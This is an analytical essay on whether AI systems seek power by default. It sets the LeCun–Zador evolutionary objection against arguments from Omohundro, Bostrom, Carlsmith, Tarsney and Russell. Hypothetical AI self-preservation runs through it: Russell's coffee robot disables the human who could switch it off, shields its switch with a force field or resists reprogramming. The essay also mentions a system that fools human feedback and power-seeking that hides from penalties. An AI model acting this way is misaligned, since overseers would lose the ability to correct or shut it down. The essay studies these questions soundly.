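# Existence proofs and base rates as evidence about default power-seeking in AI

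## Instrumental convergence and the objection that drives for power come from evolution

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue some of the same means, because means such as staying in operation and holding resources help with almost any aim. Researchers who fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often base part of their case on this thesis. If it holds for AI systems, a system with a harmless task could come to resist shutdown or gather resources that nobody meant it to have. Some critics reply that humans want power because natural selection made them want it, and that machines have no such history. The evidence that could settle the dispute depends on what each side claims, and the critics have made two different claims.

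### Agents, goals and rewards

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), describes an artificial agent roughly as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. People are agents too. Carlsmith's (2021) report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of someone who wants to travel to New York and so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack.

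Suppose she is going there to see her sister. Seeing her sister is her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake. The ticket and the early alarm are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help with something else. She would drop both if her sister decided to visit her instead. Her policy is her rule for choosing an action in each situation. If the flight is on time, she goes to the gate, and if the airline cancels it, she looks for a train.

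A program could learn to plan such trips by reinforcement learning. It tries out actions, receives a numerical score (the reward), and adjusts its policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If it earns one point each time a simulated traveller reaches New York and nothing otherwise, then after enough trials it will probably buy tickets. Buying them earns no points itself, but trips without tickets score zero. This does not settle whether the program has a goal in the sense that the traveller does. The reward is a training signal, and a trained system can end up pursuing something that was merely correlated with it.

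The thesis of instrumental convergence is about means that are useful for many different goals. Most of the traveller's means are useful only for her trip. A ticket to New York wouldn't help someone who wants to stay at home and write a novel, but money and staying alive would help them both.

### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The paper claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show a number of "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. His standard example, which he also used in a conference talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot that chooses the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Because the robot can't play chess when switched off, it ranks any course of action that ends with it switched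 off very low, and it will act to prevent that. The same reasoning applies to resources, since a system with more space, time, matter and free energy can do more towards nearly any goal. Omohundro told his audience that it made no difference to him whether engineers built the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

This reasoning doesn't require the robot to fear death or enjoy owning things. Omohundro used "drive" as a technical term for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Likewise, when writers on the subject say that a machine would seek power by default, they usually mean that it would do so unless someone took special measures against it. Much of the later argument depends on that qualification.

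In a short post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro remarked that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the chess argument, while very smart people kept disputing it loudly. The post's one-sentence argument may explain some of the resistance. It concludes that to play good chess, you "should try to keep yourself from being turned off". A critic can grant that staying on would serve the goal and still doubt that any machine people actually build would try to do so.

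Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the thesis in the form that most later writers quote. He wrote that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", which implies that they "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the claim that these values are useful and the claim that agents will pursue them as separate claims that need separate support.

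Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He observed that filling out a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say that humans have a drive to do it. He made the same point about survival. Humans seem to value their own survival for its own sake. Designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its survival, but under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still have reason to keep existing, because its present goal concerns the future and it can do more to achieve that goal if it survives.

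On this account, even an agent with a small goal can have reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then check again. Each check adds a little to the probability of success, though less than the one before. The agent has reason to continue only as long as it gives up nothing that matters by using the resources and has no better use for its time. Bostrom attached similar conditions to the thesis generally. An agent may find that more resources are not worth the effort if it has no easy way to acquire them or if its rivals have already secured them.

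The word "power" became central to the discussion somewhat later. As Tarsney notes, the concept plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's, but it naturally covers most of what they listed, because survival, resources, information and improved cognition all increase what an agent can achieve. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to find one it prefers.

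Under such a broad definition, almost any competent action gains some power, including buying a plane ticket. The power-seeking that matters for risk is gaining or keeping resources, access or control beyond what the task needs or the overseers permit. For example, a booking program would be seeking power in this sense if it accessed a second account without permission, but not if it only spent its allotted budget on a fare.

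### The objection from evolution

In September 2019, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, published the best-known statement of the opposing view, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in *Scientific American*. They named weaponisation and economic disruption among AI's real dangers, but they thought the fear of a machine takeover confused intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance.

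They thought it understandable that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence was key to social dominance and reproductive success. But they argued that intelligence is an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, and no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do. It helps an organism achieve its goals but doesn't determine what they are. The goals of living things, survival above all, come from natural selection, which wired them as instincts into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems didn't go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

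LeCun and Zador also cited evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for rank. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

The two sides agree on much of this. Bostrom opened his paper with a warning against reading human passions into machines. He wrote that an intelligent alien would have evolved, and so might care about food, injury or offspring, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. He also defended the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This is very close to LeCun and Zador's remark that intelligence provides the means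 and not the goal. The two sides differ on what happens once a system has a goal. LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. In Omohundro's example, a chess robot pursuing its goal in this way starts to reason about its off switch. LeCun and Zador's article does not address that step.

The animal examples do not quite supply the missing evidence either. They show that intelligence without a taste for dominance is possible, which Bostrom would grant. To count against instrumental convergence, they would have to be cases in which an animal could easily gain dominance, could see that it would help, and still passed it up. Carlsmith deals with a similar objection about people, many of whom do not strongly seek power. He cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who offered women as an example of a highly advanced intelligence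 that evolved without a conqueror's temperament. Carlsmith answers that the behaviour depends on circumstances. Most humans have little reason to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the expected return is too low, yet most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. This seems right, but it also partly supports the critics, since it means that power-seeking depends on an agent's abilities, constraints and scruples as well as on its capacity to plan.

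### A strong version and a modest one

The evolutionary objection can be read in two ways. The strong version is that an agent will not seek power unless natural selection, a programmer or a reward for power itself gave it a drive to do so. *Don't Fear the Terminator* comes close to this version.

Carlsmith replies that some versions of the objection neglect the argument they are meant to answer. Defenders of instrumental convergence reason that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a machine with problematic objectives has an incentive to get it. They do not infer that machines will seek power from the fact that humans do. Similarly, the traveller wants an airline ticket because it is useful for her trip, even though humans did not evolve a drive for airline tickets.

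Carlsmith adds that some methods of training AI resemble evolution in some ways, as when many agents learn in competition, so the premise that machines do not undergo selection may not hold for all of them. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels hold that AI able to evolve might pose risks long before it reached human-level intelligence. For AI of that kind, the argument that drives for power come from evolution would be a reason to expect power-seeking.

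The modest version is harder to answer, and Carlsmith takes it more seriously. Humans evolved without anyone trying to prevent power-seeking, which evolution directly favoured in many settings, whereas developers can try to prevent it in AI. So it may not be very hard to train a system that avoids seeking power in unintended ways across a wide enough range of situations. LeCun argued along these lines in the online exchange that followed his article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that designers could easily add safeguards to a machine's objective and that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired ones.

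Someone who holds the modest version of the objection can accept Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, and reply that counteracting it will be easy. Tarsney separates two premises that the argument for catastrophic risk needs. The first is that AI systems tend by default to pursue power, and the second is that developers will find it hard to be confident, before they deploy a system, that they have trained this tendency out. The modest critic disputes only the second. Tarsney defends part of the case for the first and says it is currently unclear whether removing such tendencies will be hard.

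Carlsmith sees a real possibility that a misaligned AI system would not seek power. For example, a system in charge of an electrical grid might, through some fault in its objectives, plan to supply only one town when its designers wanted it to supply two. It would be misaligned, but it might never consider breaking into extra computers or resisting its operators. Training presumably selects strongly against power-seeking that overseers can observe, and perhaps against the thinking behind it. Designers might also favour objectives with short time horizons, which leave less time for the system to benefit from gaining power. But Carlsmith questions how stable such a system would be, because it understands the world well enough to see that more power would serve its faulty objective, and its planning has to ignore that fact every time. He calls this "a delicate dance", though he allows that it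 may be easy in practice.

Training on human feedback rewards what the overseer sees. When researchers used it to train a system to grasp an object, the system learned to place its hand so that it looked to the human as if it were grasping. Penalising power-seeking could backfire for the same reason. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that because power-seeking often leads to outcomes that earn reward, penalising the visible cases might reward discreet ones.

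The other difficulty arises even when the feedback is accurate. Carlsmith imagines a system that learns to leave mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to find green arrows rather than exits, and only a maze with the arrow somewhere else would reveal this. He notes that some see human evolution the same way, since selection favoured passing on genes but produced creatures that use birth control. That example makes it somewhat less reassuring that evolution was not trying to prevent power-seeking, because even selection for passing on genes gave humans only rough substitutes for that goal. Both difficulties are reasons why training might fail, but Carlsmith calls their frequency an open empirical question.

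The two versions therefore call for different evidence. An existence proof is one genuine instance, constructed or observed, which shows that something is possible. A base rate is the share of cases in a stated population in which a behaviour occurs. The strong version is that no agent comes to seek power without a built-in drive, so a single agent that did would refute it. Even a hundred such agents would not refute the modest version, because it concerns what remains after developers have tried to remove the behaviour. A high base rate among systems that nobody tried to correct would not refute it either, and a rate of zero would not confirm it if the tests gave the systems no power worth taking.

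## The different claims that pass under the name of power-seeking

The strong and modest versions of the evolutionary objection contradict different claims, and defenders of instrumental convergence also use one name for different claims. Someone who writes that AI systems will seek power may mean only that a power-seeking system is possible, or may mean that AI systems will take over the world. Evidence for the first claim is often not evidence for the second.

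### Five claims

The weakest claim is that at least one agent could come to seek power without a built-in drive. The strong version of the objection is that none could. It could happen through learned acquisitiveness, in which training leads an agent to gather resources even though nobody built in a drive to do so or directly rewarded it.

Defenders also claim that power would help with most goals. This is a claim about goals and situations, so it could be true even if no agent ever sought power. Similarly, a spare key would be useful to most householders, though many never get one.

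The claim that many trained agents will pursue power is about behaviour. Its reference class is the agents that developers actually train, whereas a claim about how useful power is can cover every goal an agent could conceivably have.

A more specific claim is that deployed systems seek power at some rate under ordinary conditions. Ordinary conditions exclude elicitation, where researchers adjust a test until the behaviour appears. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a booking program and each copy arranges 1,000 trips. On 20 of those trips, each handled by a different copy, the program gets into a second account without permission. The rate is one in 50,000 if the company counts trips and one in 50 if it counts copies. Both rates are correct, but neither means much unless the company states the reference class.

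The strongest claim is that AI systems will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. This claim concerns the degree of power-seeking, so the five claims are only roughly in order of strength: a single system could in principle go that far even if very few deployed systems sought power.

### What "useful for most goals" means

Tarsney makes the claim about usefulness precise. His agent chooses between paths, each of which makes available a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he randomly draws its utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The draw must not favour any outcome or rule out any utility function, and it must almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. The agent takes the path with the highest expected utility and breaks ties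 at random.

In this model, power can be a weakly, strictly or absolutely convergent goal. It is weakly convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to take the path with more power as the path with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to take the path with more power, and absolutely convergent if the agent takes that path with probability 1.

For example, suppose one ticket is good only for New York and another, at the same price, is good for New York or Boston. If travellers are never indifferent between the two cities, a randomly drawn traveller prefers Boston half the time and takes the flexible ticket. The other half of the time she prefers New York, so either ticket suits her equally and she tosses a coin. She therefore takes the flexible ticket with probability 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4. Tarsney proves that convergence is always strict when one path adds lotteries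 and removes none. It is absolute when the path widens the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might if it improved a traveller's chances of reaching any destination.

Tarsney grants that most real choices involve trade-offs, so an agent's options will rarely, if ever, fit this pattern. If the flexible ticket costs more, a traveller who wants to go to New York has a reason to refuse it. The 3/4 figure also applies to randomly drawn goals, whereas most people queueing for a New York flight want to go to New York. Thorstad raises a similar objection to earlier theorems on power-seeking.

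### From useful to pursued

Thorstad separates two claims in Bostrom's definition, which he names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that several values would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such values. He observes that many later writers state the thesis essentially as Goal Realization, and assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

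Thorstad gives money as a counterexample. It would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He may sometimes compromise on these values, but he won't abandon them even for a large gain. An agent with several goals can reject something that would help with one of them because it would harm the others.

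A defender could answer that robbing a bank isn't useful to Thorstad once all of his goals count, so the example doesn't show an agent declining to pursue what is useful to it. That is a fair reply, but it makes usefulness much harder to establish, because nobody could then tell whether taking power would be useful to an agent without knowing what else the agent values. On either reading of "useful", predicting behaviour requires a premise about the agent's other values. The example doesn't show that AI systems will have scruples like Thorstad's, and whether they do presumably depends on how developers train them.

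Some defenders accept part of this. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which argues that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Carlsmith describes his version of instrumental convergence as an empirical claim rather than a conceptual one. He claims that if a system plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, people should expect "in general and by default" that some inputs would lead it to seek power in unintended ways.

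Goal Pursuit also leaves open how much power an agent will pursue. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for money. Hardly anyone seeks total and permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. Thorstad therefore thinks the argument for existential risk needs a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain values so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

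A system can be misaligned without threatening anyone. Thorstad gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. He suggests that the argument needs much worse misalignment, such as a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values another goal so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm. Carlsmith likewise accepts that some misaligned power-seeking is not particularly dangerous. He borrows an example from Ben Garfinkel, in which a robot police officer pins down the wrong person but otherwise follows human instructions.

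### What a system can do and what it tends to do

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as something a system can do and a propensity as something it tends to do. If a booking program breaks into a second account on a tester's orders, the tester learns about its capability. The tester learns something about its propensity if the program breaks in when it could have finished the job without doing so.

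A program that doesn't break into the account is harder to interpret. It may have no tendency to break in, or it may lack the skill. It may also have the skill but have failed on that attempt. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes between having a capability and successfully showing it.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a way to measure propensities. Standard models of test results make the probability of success rise with ability:

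P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the probability rises, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. But a tendency can help with a task up to a point and then do harm. The researchers therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Performance plausibly depends on resource-gathering in this way. If the tendency is too weak, a booking program books nothing because it doesn't spend its budget, and if it is too strong, the program uses a second account without permission.

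One of their examples shows how to measure the strength of a bias. A system biased towards red objects has to choose the pot that holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight bias is enough to make it choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong bias is. To measure how strongly an agent seeks power, a tester would similarly have to vary what the agent gives up to get it.

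Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards one end or the other of four tendencies: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to make claims about things they don't know. Their propensity estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and propensity and capability together predicted results better than either did alone. This is encouraging for the method, but it mainly shows that the method can track a shift the researchers induced, and none of the four tendencies was power-seeking.

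The same researchers criticise existing propensity tests for reducing behaviour to a single score that depends on the mix of situations in the test. They add that many tests confuse tendency with ability, or ask a model what it would do without giving it a task. This last criticism weakens some of Thorstad's evidence. He told GPT-4o, which he called far from the best language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model can recognise the harm, but weaker evidence of how it would act if it had a laboratory. For the same reason, a model's written wish for power is weaker evidence that it would seek power.

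### The evidence that bears on each claim

| Claim | Logical form | Evidence that could establish it | Evidence that could refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking can arise without a built-in drive | *Some*: at least one possible agent | One genuine instance, with enough known about its design and training to rule out a built-in drive or a reward for power | A proof that no such agent is possible; failed searches only make the claim less likely |
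| Power would help with most goals | *Most*, over a stated set of goals and situations | A proof for that set, or a broad survey of tasks in which more power raises the chance of success | A demonstration that, for most goals in the set, extra power makes no difference or costs more than it brings |
| Many trained agents will pursue power | *Many*, over trained agents | Frequent power-seeking in a representative sample of agents that have the ability and the opportunity | Rare or absent power-seeking in such a sample |
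| Deployed systems do so at some rate under ordinary conditions | *A rate*, over deployed systems or runs | A count of cases and of all runs in ordinary use, with a reliable way to detect cases | A count clearly different from the rate claimed |
| They pursue power far enough to disempower humanity | *A degree* | Evidence that capable systems keep seeking more as the opportunities and the costs to others grow | Evidence that their pursuit stops well short of this even when more power is within reach |

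The claim about deployed systems is almost empty without a number, since every behaviour has some rate, even if that rate is zero. The claim about degree concerns what systems try to do, not whether they would succeed. Carlsmith warns that getting from seeking power to holding it, especially on a large scale, is far from trivial.

### The logical form of Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. With the labels that Thorstad gives them, they are:

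1. **Possibility.** It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would gain them.
2. **Incentives.** There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
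4. **Power-seeking.** Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with a high impact, for example by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. **Disempowerment.** Some of this power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** This will be an existential catastrophe.

Critics ask how often AI systems seek power, and the answer matters far more to some of these premises than to others. Counting cases of power-seeking would do little to settle three of them. One working system would be enough to prove the premise about possibility, the premise about incentives depends on what developers stand to gain, and the premise about catastrophe is largely a judgement of value.

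Alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build a safe system with how hard it is to build an unsafe one, so evidence for it has to cover both. Suppose that 90% of booking programs break into second accounts if nobody trains them not to, but a week of extra training reliably stops them all. Despite the high base rate, a safe program is barely harder to build. If only 2% break in, but nobody can find or correct those programs, a safe program may be much harder to build. As with the modest version of the objection, the relevant rate is the one that remains after developers have done their best to reduce it. For this premise, the effort they needed to reduce it also matters.

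Carlsmith also distinguishes two standards of safety. A system meets the full standard if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input, and it meets the practical standard if it does not do so on any input it will in fact receive. One genuine failure in a contrived test shows that a system falls short of the full standard, but whether it falls short of the practical standard depends on which inputs it receives in use. Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment, to which he assigns a probability of 40%, uses the practical standard.

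The power-seeking premise is an existential claim about "some" systems, so a critic cannot refute it by showing that most systems behave well. A laboratory example today can't prove it either, because the premise is about future deployed systems and requires far more harm than, for example, a program with a second account would cause. Frequency still matters indirectly, because even a low rate can make at least one case likely if enough systems are in use. Carlsmith gives the premise a 65% probability if the earlier premises hold. He explains that if safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, people are probably building unsafe ones. Much of the uncertainty about frequency in his argument therefore comes from the premise about alignment difficulty.

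Disempowerment is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith gives it a 40% probability on the same terms. His claim is weaker than Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit in two respects. Thorstad's claim is that a wide range of agents would each be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Carlsmith's requires only some systems to seek power, and their efforts may add up to a catastrophe even if none of them would cause one alone. A critic could therefore refute Catastrophic Goal Pursuit without refuting Carlsmith's premise. But a defender who relies on the weaker claim can't argue that almost any agent would behave this way, and has to explain why the agents people build and deploy would include the few that would.

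## What one constructed example proves: the coffee robot

The weakest of the five claims is that at least one agent could come to seek power without a built-in drive. A single example would prove it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell offered one in a public Facebook thread in September 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread, which LeCun started by posting his article with Zador. A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would interfere with that goal. Russell supported him with a simpler example, a machine that only fetches coffee.

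### The robot and its button

Russell described the machine as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of an agent that collects rewards as its actions move it between states. Whoever writes an MDP chooses the states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that achieves the highest possible expected total reward.

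In Russell's Markov decision process, the only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some probability, "however small", that a human will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell concluded that the optimal solution necessarily includes pressing the button, even though he had given the robot no hatred, desire for power, emotions or survival instinct.

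He did not put numbers on the example, but it is easy to do so. Let the coffee be worth 1, let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off before it delivers, and let k be what it costs the robot to disable the human. Assume that pressing the button removes the risk entirely. The expected values are:

Not pressing: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

Pressing: 1 − k

The robot therefore presses when k is less than p. Suppose p = 0.01. If pressing loses nothing (k = 0), pressing is worth 1 and not pressing is worth 0.99, so the robot presses. If k = 0.05, pressing is worth 0.95, so a robot with the same goal does not press.

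So Russell's "necessarily" holds only if pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's reward. Pressing can reduce it even if nobody adds a penalty for harming people. Many MDPs discount later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay. If pressing the button delays the coffee by one step, pressing is worth γ instead of 1, and k equals 1 − γ. With γ = 0.999 the robot presses the button, but with γ = 0.95 it doesn't, because the loss from the delay outweighs the benefit of pressing.

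In an earlier *Vanity Fair* interview, which LeCun quoted in the thread, Russell had made the broader claim that any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve its existence. He added that a robot threatened on its way to the coffee would kill, because it has to counter any risk to the coffee. The calculation supports the claim about self-preservation for goals like the coffee robot's, since removing the threat is worth p to the robot, but it doesn't support the claim about killing, because countering a risk is worthwhile only if the robot loses less by doing so than it would expect to lose from the risk.

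### When one counterexample is enough

The philosopher Dirk Schlimm sets out the logic of such examples in *Learning from the existence of models* (2008). If H is necessary for G, then everything with G also has H, or ∀x (Gx → Hx). One thing that has G but lacks H therefore refutes the claim that H is necessary for G.

Schlimm's cases come from the history of psychology. Around 1930 the psychologist Clark Hull built an electrical device with two switches and a light bulb. At first only one switch lit the bulb, but after Hull repeatedly turned on both together, the other switch lit it alone, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. Hull wanted to counter the belief that such adaptation required a soul or some other non-mechanical principle. Two decades later the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter challenged the belief that complex behaviour requires many components. He built a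 robot with only two functional units, and it could find a light and steer round obstacles on the way.

In the coffee example, the optimal policy disables the person who could switch the robot off, even though the robot has no built-in drive for power or survival. This refutes the strong version of the evolutionary objection, which says that such behavior requires such a drive. It doesn't matter that Russell put the button there himself, because the button only gave the robot an opportunity, and the motive came from the goal of fetching coffee.

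A single example refutes a denial only if the denial is universal, which is true of the strong version but not the modest one. The example must also lack the supposedly necessary ingredient, so a robot rewarded for every minute it stayed on would not count.

The example must also be a genuine case of the behaviour, and Schlimm expects disputes about this. Someone could accept everything Hull's device did and still doubt that learning is only conditioned reflexes. A critic of Russell could likewise say that an optimal policy is only a rule that maximises a number, and that nothing in the MDP wants anything. But this reply concedes much of Russell's point, because the fear was about what machines would do, and the policy disables the human whether or not anything in the MDP wants to.

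Finally, the example has to belong to the population that the denial covers. A mathematical agent is among all possible agents but not among the machines that people have trained, so it can't refute a denial about those machines.

A second exchange in the thread had the same logical form but a weaker counterexample. LeCun wrote that existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed to be threats. Russell answered that people created corporations to maximise a fixed objective, not to endanger humanity, and that fossil-fuel companies became powerful enough to endanger it anyway through climate change. He said only that many people argue that climate change is an existential or near-existential threat. Anyone who disagrees with them can reject this counterexample, but has no similar grounds for rejecting the coffee arithmetic.

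### Why a toy is good enough for this purpose

The coffee robot is very artificial, but an artificial example can still be informative. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in "In Defense of External Invalidity" (1983). He argued that researchers often don't intend their laboratory findings to generalise to everyday life. Such findings can be interesting because they show what can occur, "even if it rarely does".

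Artificiality can even help. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to* (2023), which builds on Mook's article, quotes his remark that an experiment may show the power of a phenomenon by producing it under unnatural conditions "that ought to preclude it". Russell's MDP does something like this, because if drives for self-protection come from evolution, a machine with no ancestors, emotions or testosterone should lack them. With a more realistic robot, a reader could suspect that it had somehow acquired such a drive.

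The same article shows what goes wrong when researchers stop at this stage. In one example, the psychologists Song and Schwarz found that people rated food additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful than those with easy names. Bahník and Vranka later got the same result with the original ten names, but when they generated 50 new names by a standard procedure, the relationship disappeared. Similarly, drug researchers identify thousands of molecules that have some effect under highly specific conditions, but more than 99% prove useless in more complex tests. The coffee robot also presses its button under specific conditions: its only objective is coffee, somebody may switch it off, and it can easily prevent this.

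### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun said he understood the argument but considered it relevant only in a fantasy world, where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would be foolish enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He compared the argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

This is a good answer for Russell's MDP. Pressing the button gains the robot at most 1, the value of the coffee, so any penalty above 1 for disabling the human stops the robot from pressing it, however likely the human is to switch the robot off. The Scientific American article quotes a safeguard of this type, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being.

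But a penalty covers only the actions its designers thought of. Zador himself supplied an example when he argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could instead put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are trying to avoid that too. Suppose a penalty raises the reduction in the robot's reward for using the button to 2, but using the force field reduces it by only 0.002. With p = 0.01, the force field is worth 0.998 to the robot, more than the 0.99 it gets by doing nothing. In general, the robot will interfere if it can find a method that reduces its reward by less than p.

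LeCun argued that if a machine behaves in unforeseen ways, designers should be able to add new terms to its objective, as education and laws do for people. He expected this to be much easier than with people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. This is probably true of most machines, but the coffee robot would have the same reason to resist a new objective as to resist shutdown. Being reprogrammed to make tea would stop it from getting coffee, just as being switched off would. Updating the objective therefore works only if the robot can't easily prevent the update or has no reason to.

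The participants also disagreed about whether competent people would deploy a bad objective. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, because the standard way to build AI assumes a fixed, known objective, such as maximising clicks on social media. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw nothing unusual in a company correcting bad side effects as they emerge. The case supports both of them, because it shows that a capable company can deploy a bad objective and can also replace one, but it doesn't show how often either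 happens.

### Retaliation, and "a set of measure 0"

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was optimal. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky because they may retaliate or may have built robots to protect themselves. LeCun added that even the most intelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and that a machine designed solely to neutralise it would win if it had similar computing resources.

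The calculation counts retaliation as part of k. If pressing the button carries a 5% chance that other people stop the robot before it delivers, then k = 0.05, and the robot refrains when p = 0.01. But if its owner is as likely as not to switch it off (p = 0.5), a 5% chance of retaliation won't deter it. Deterrence also depends on the robot's abilities, since a more capable one might find a less risky way to press the button.

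Russell retorted that Zador had changed the problem, and compared this to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. This is a fair defence of the existence proof, but it doesn't help establish how often the real world resembles Russell's MDP, which is what Zador wanted to know.

Zador estimated that the scenarios in which killing all humans is optimal are probably close to "a set of measure 0", meaning a set that takes up no room in the space that contains it, like a single point on a line. He compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a solution that is valid but not particularly natural or likely.

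The analogy is flawed because all solutions of the equation satisfy it equally well, whereas pressing a free button is strictly better than not pressing it. The analogy better fits Zador's omnipotent robot, which could protect its coffee equally well by killing people or by building a force field, so nothing in its objective favours killing. Either way, though, nobody can switch the robot off any more. Mass killing may well be rare among the scenarios in which a robot protects itself from shutdown, but an argument about power-seeking has to cover all of those scenarios.

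The set of cases in which the coffee robot presses its button is also not close to measure zero. If someone drew p and k independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, k would be smaller than p half the time. This is not an estimate for real robots, because nobody has reason to think that real values of p and k are distributed this way. But calling the set large or small has no clear meaning without a distribution, and neither Zador nor Russell stated one. Later theorems did, for randomly drawn reward functions, but drawing a reward function at random is different from training a system.

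### Whether instrumental goals are weaker

To support his claim that instrumental subgoals are weaker than hardwired objectives, LeCun asked how else one could explain why orangutans do not try to dominate. The orangutan example is open to the same objection as the animal examples in his article.

The coffee robot is a cleaner test. With p = 0.01, it will give up at most a hundredth of the coffee's value to stay on, so it won't press a button that keeps it on but reduces its reward by 0.05. Suppose we add a survival instinct, an extra reward of 9 if the robot is still on at the end. It now presses the button, because its expected reward is 10 − 0.05 = 9.95 if it does and 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 if it doesn't. It will give up as much as 0.1 to stay on, ten times as much as before, which means LeCun is right so far.

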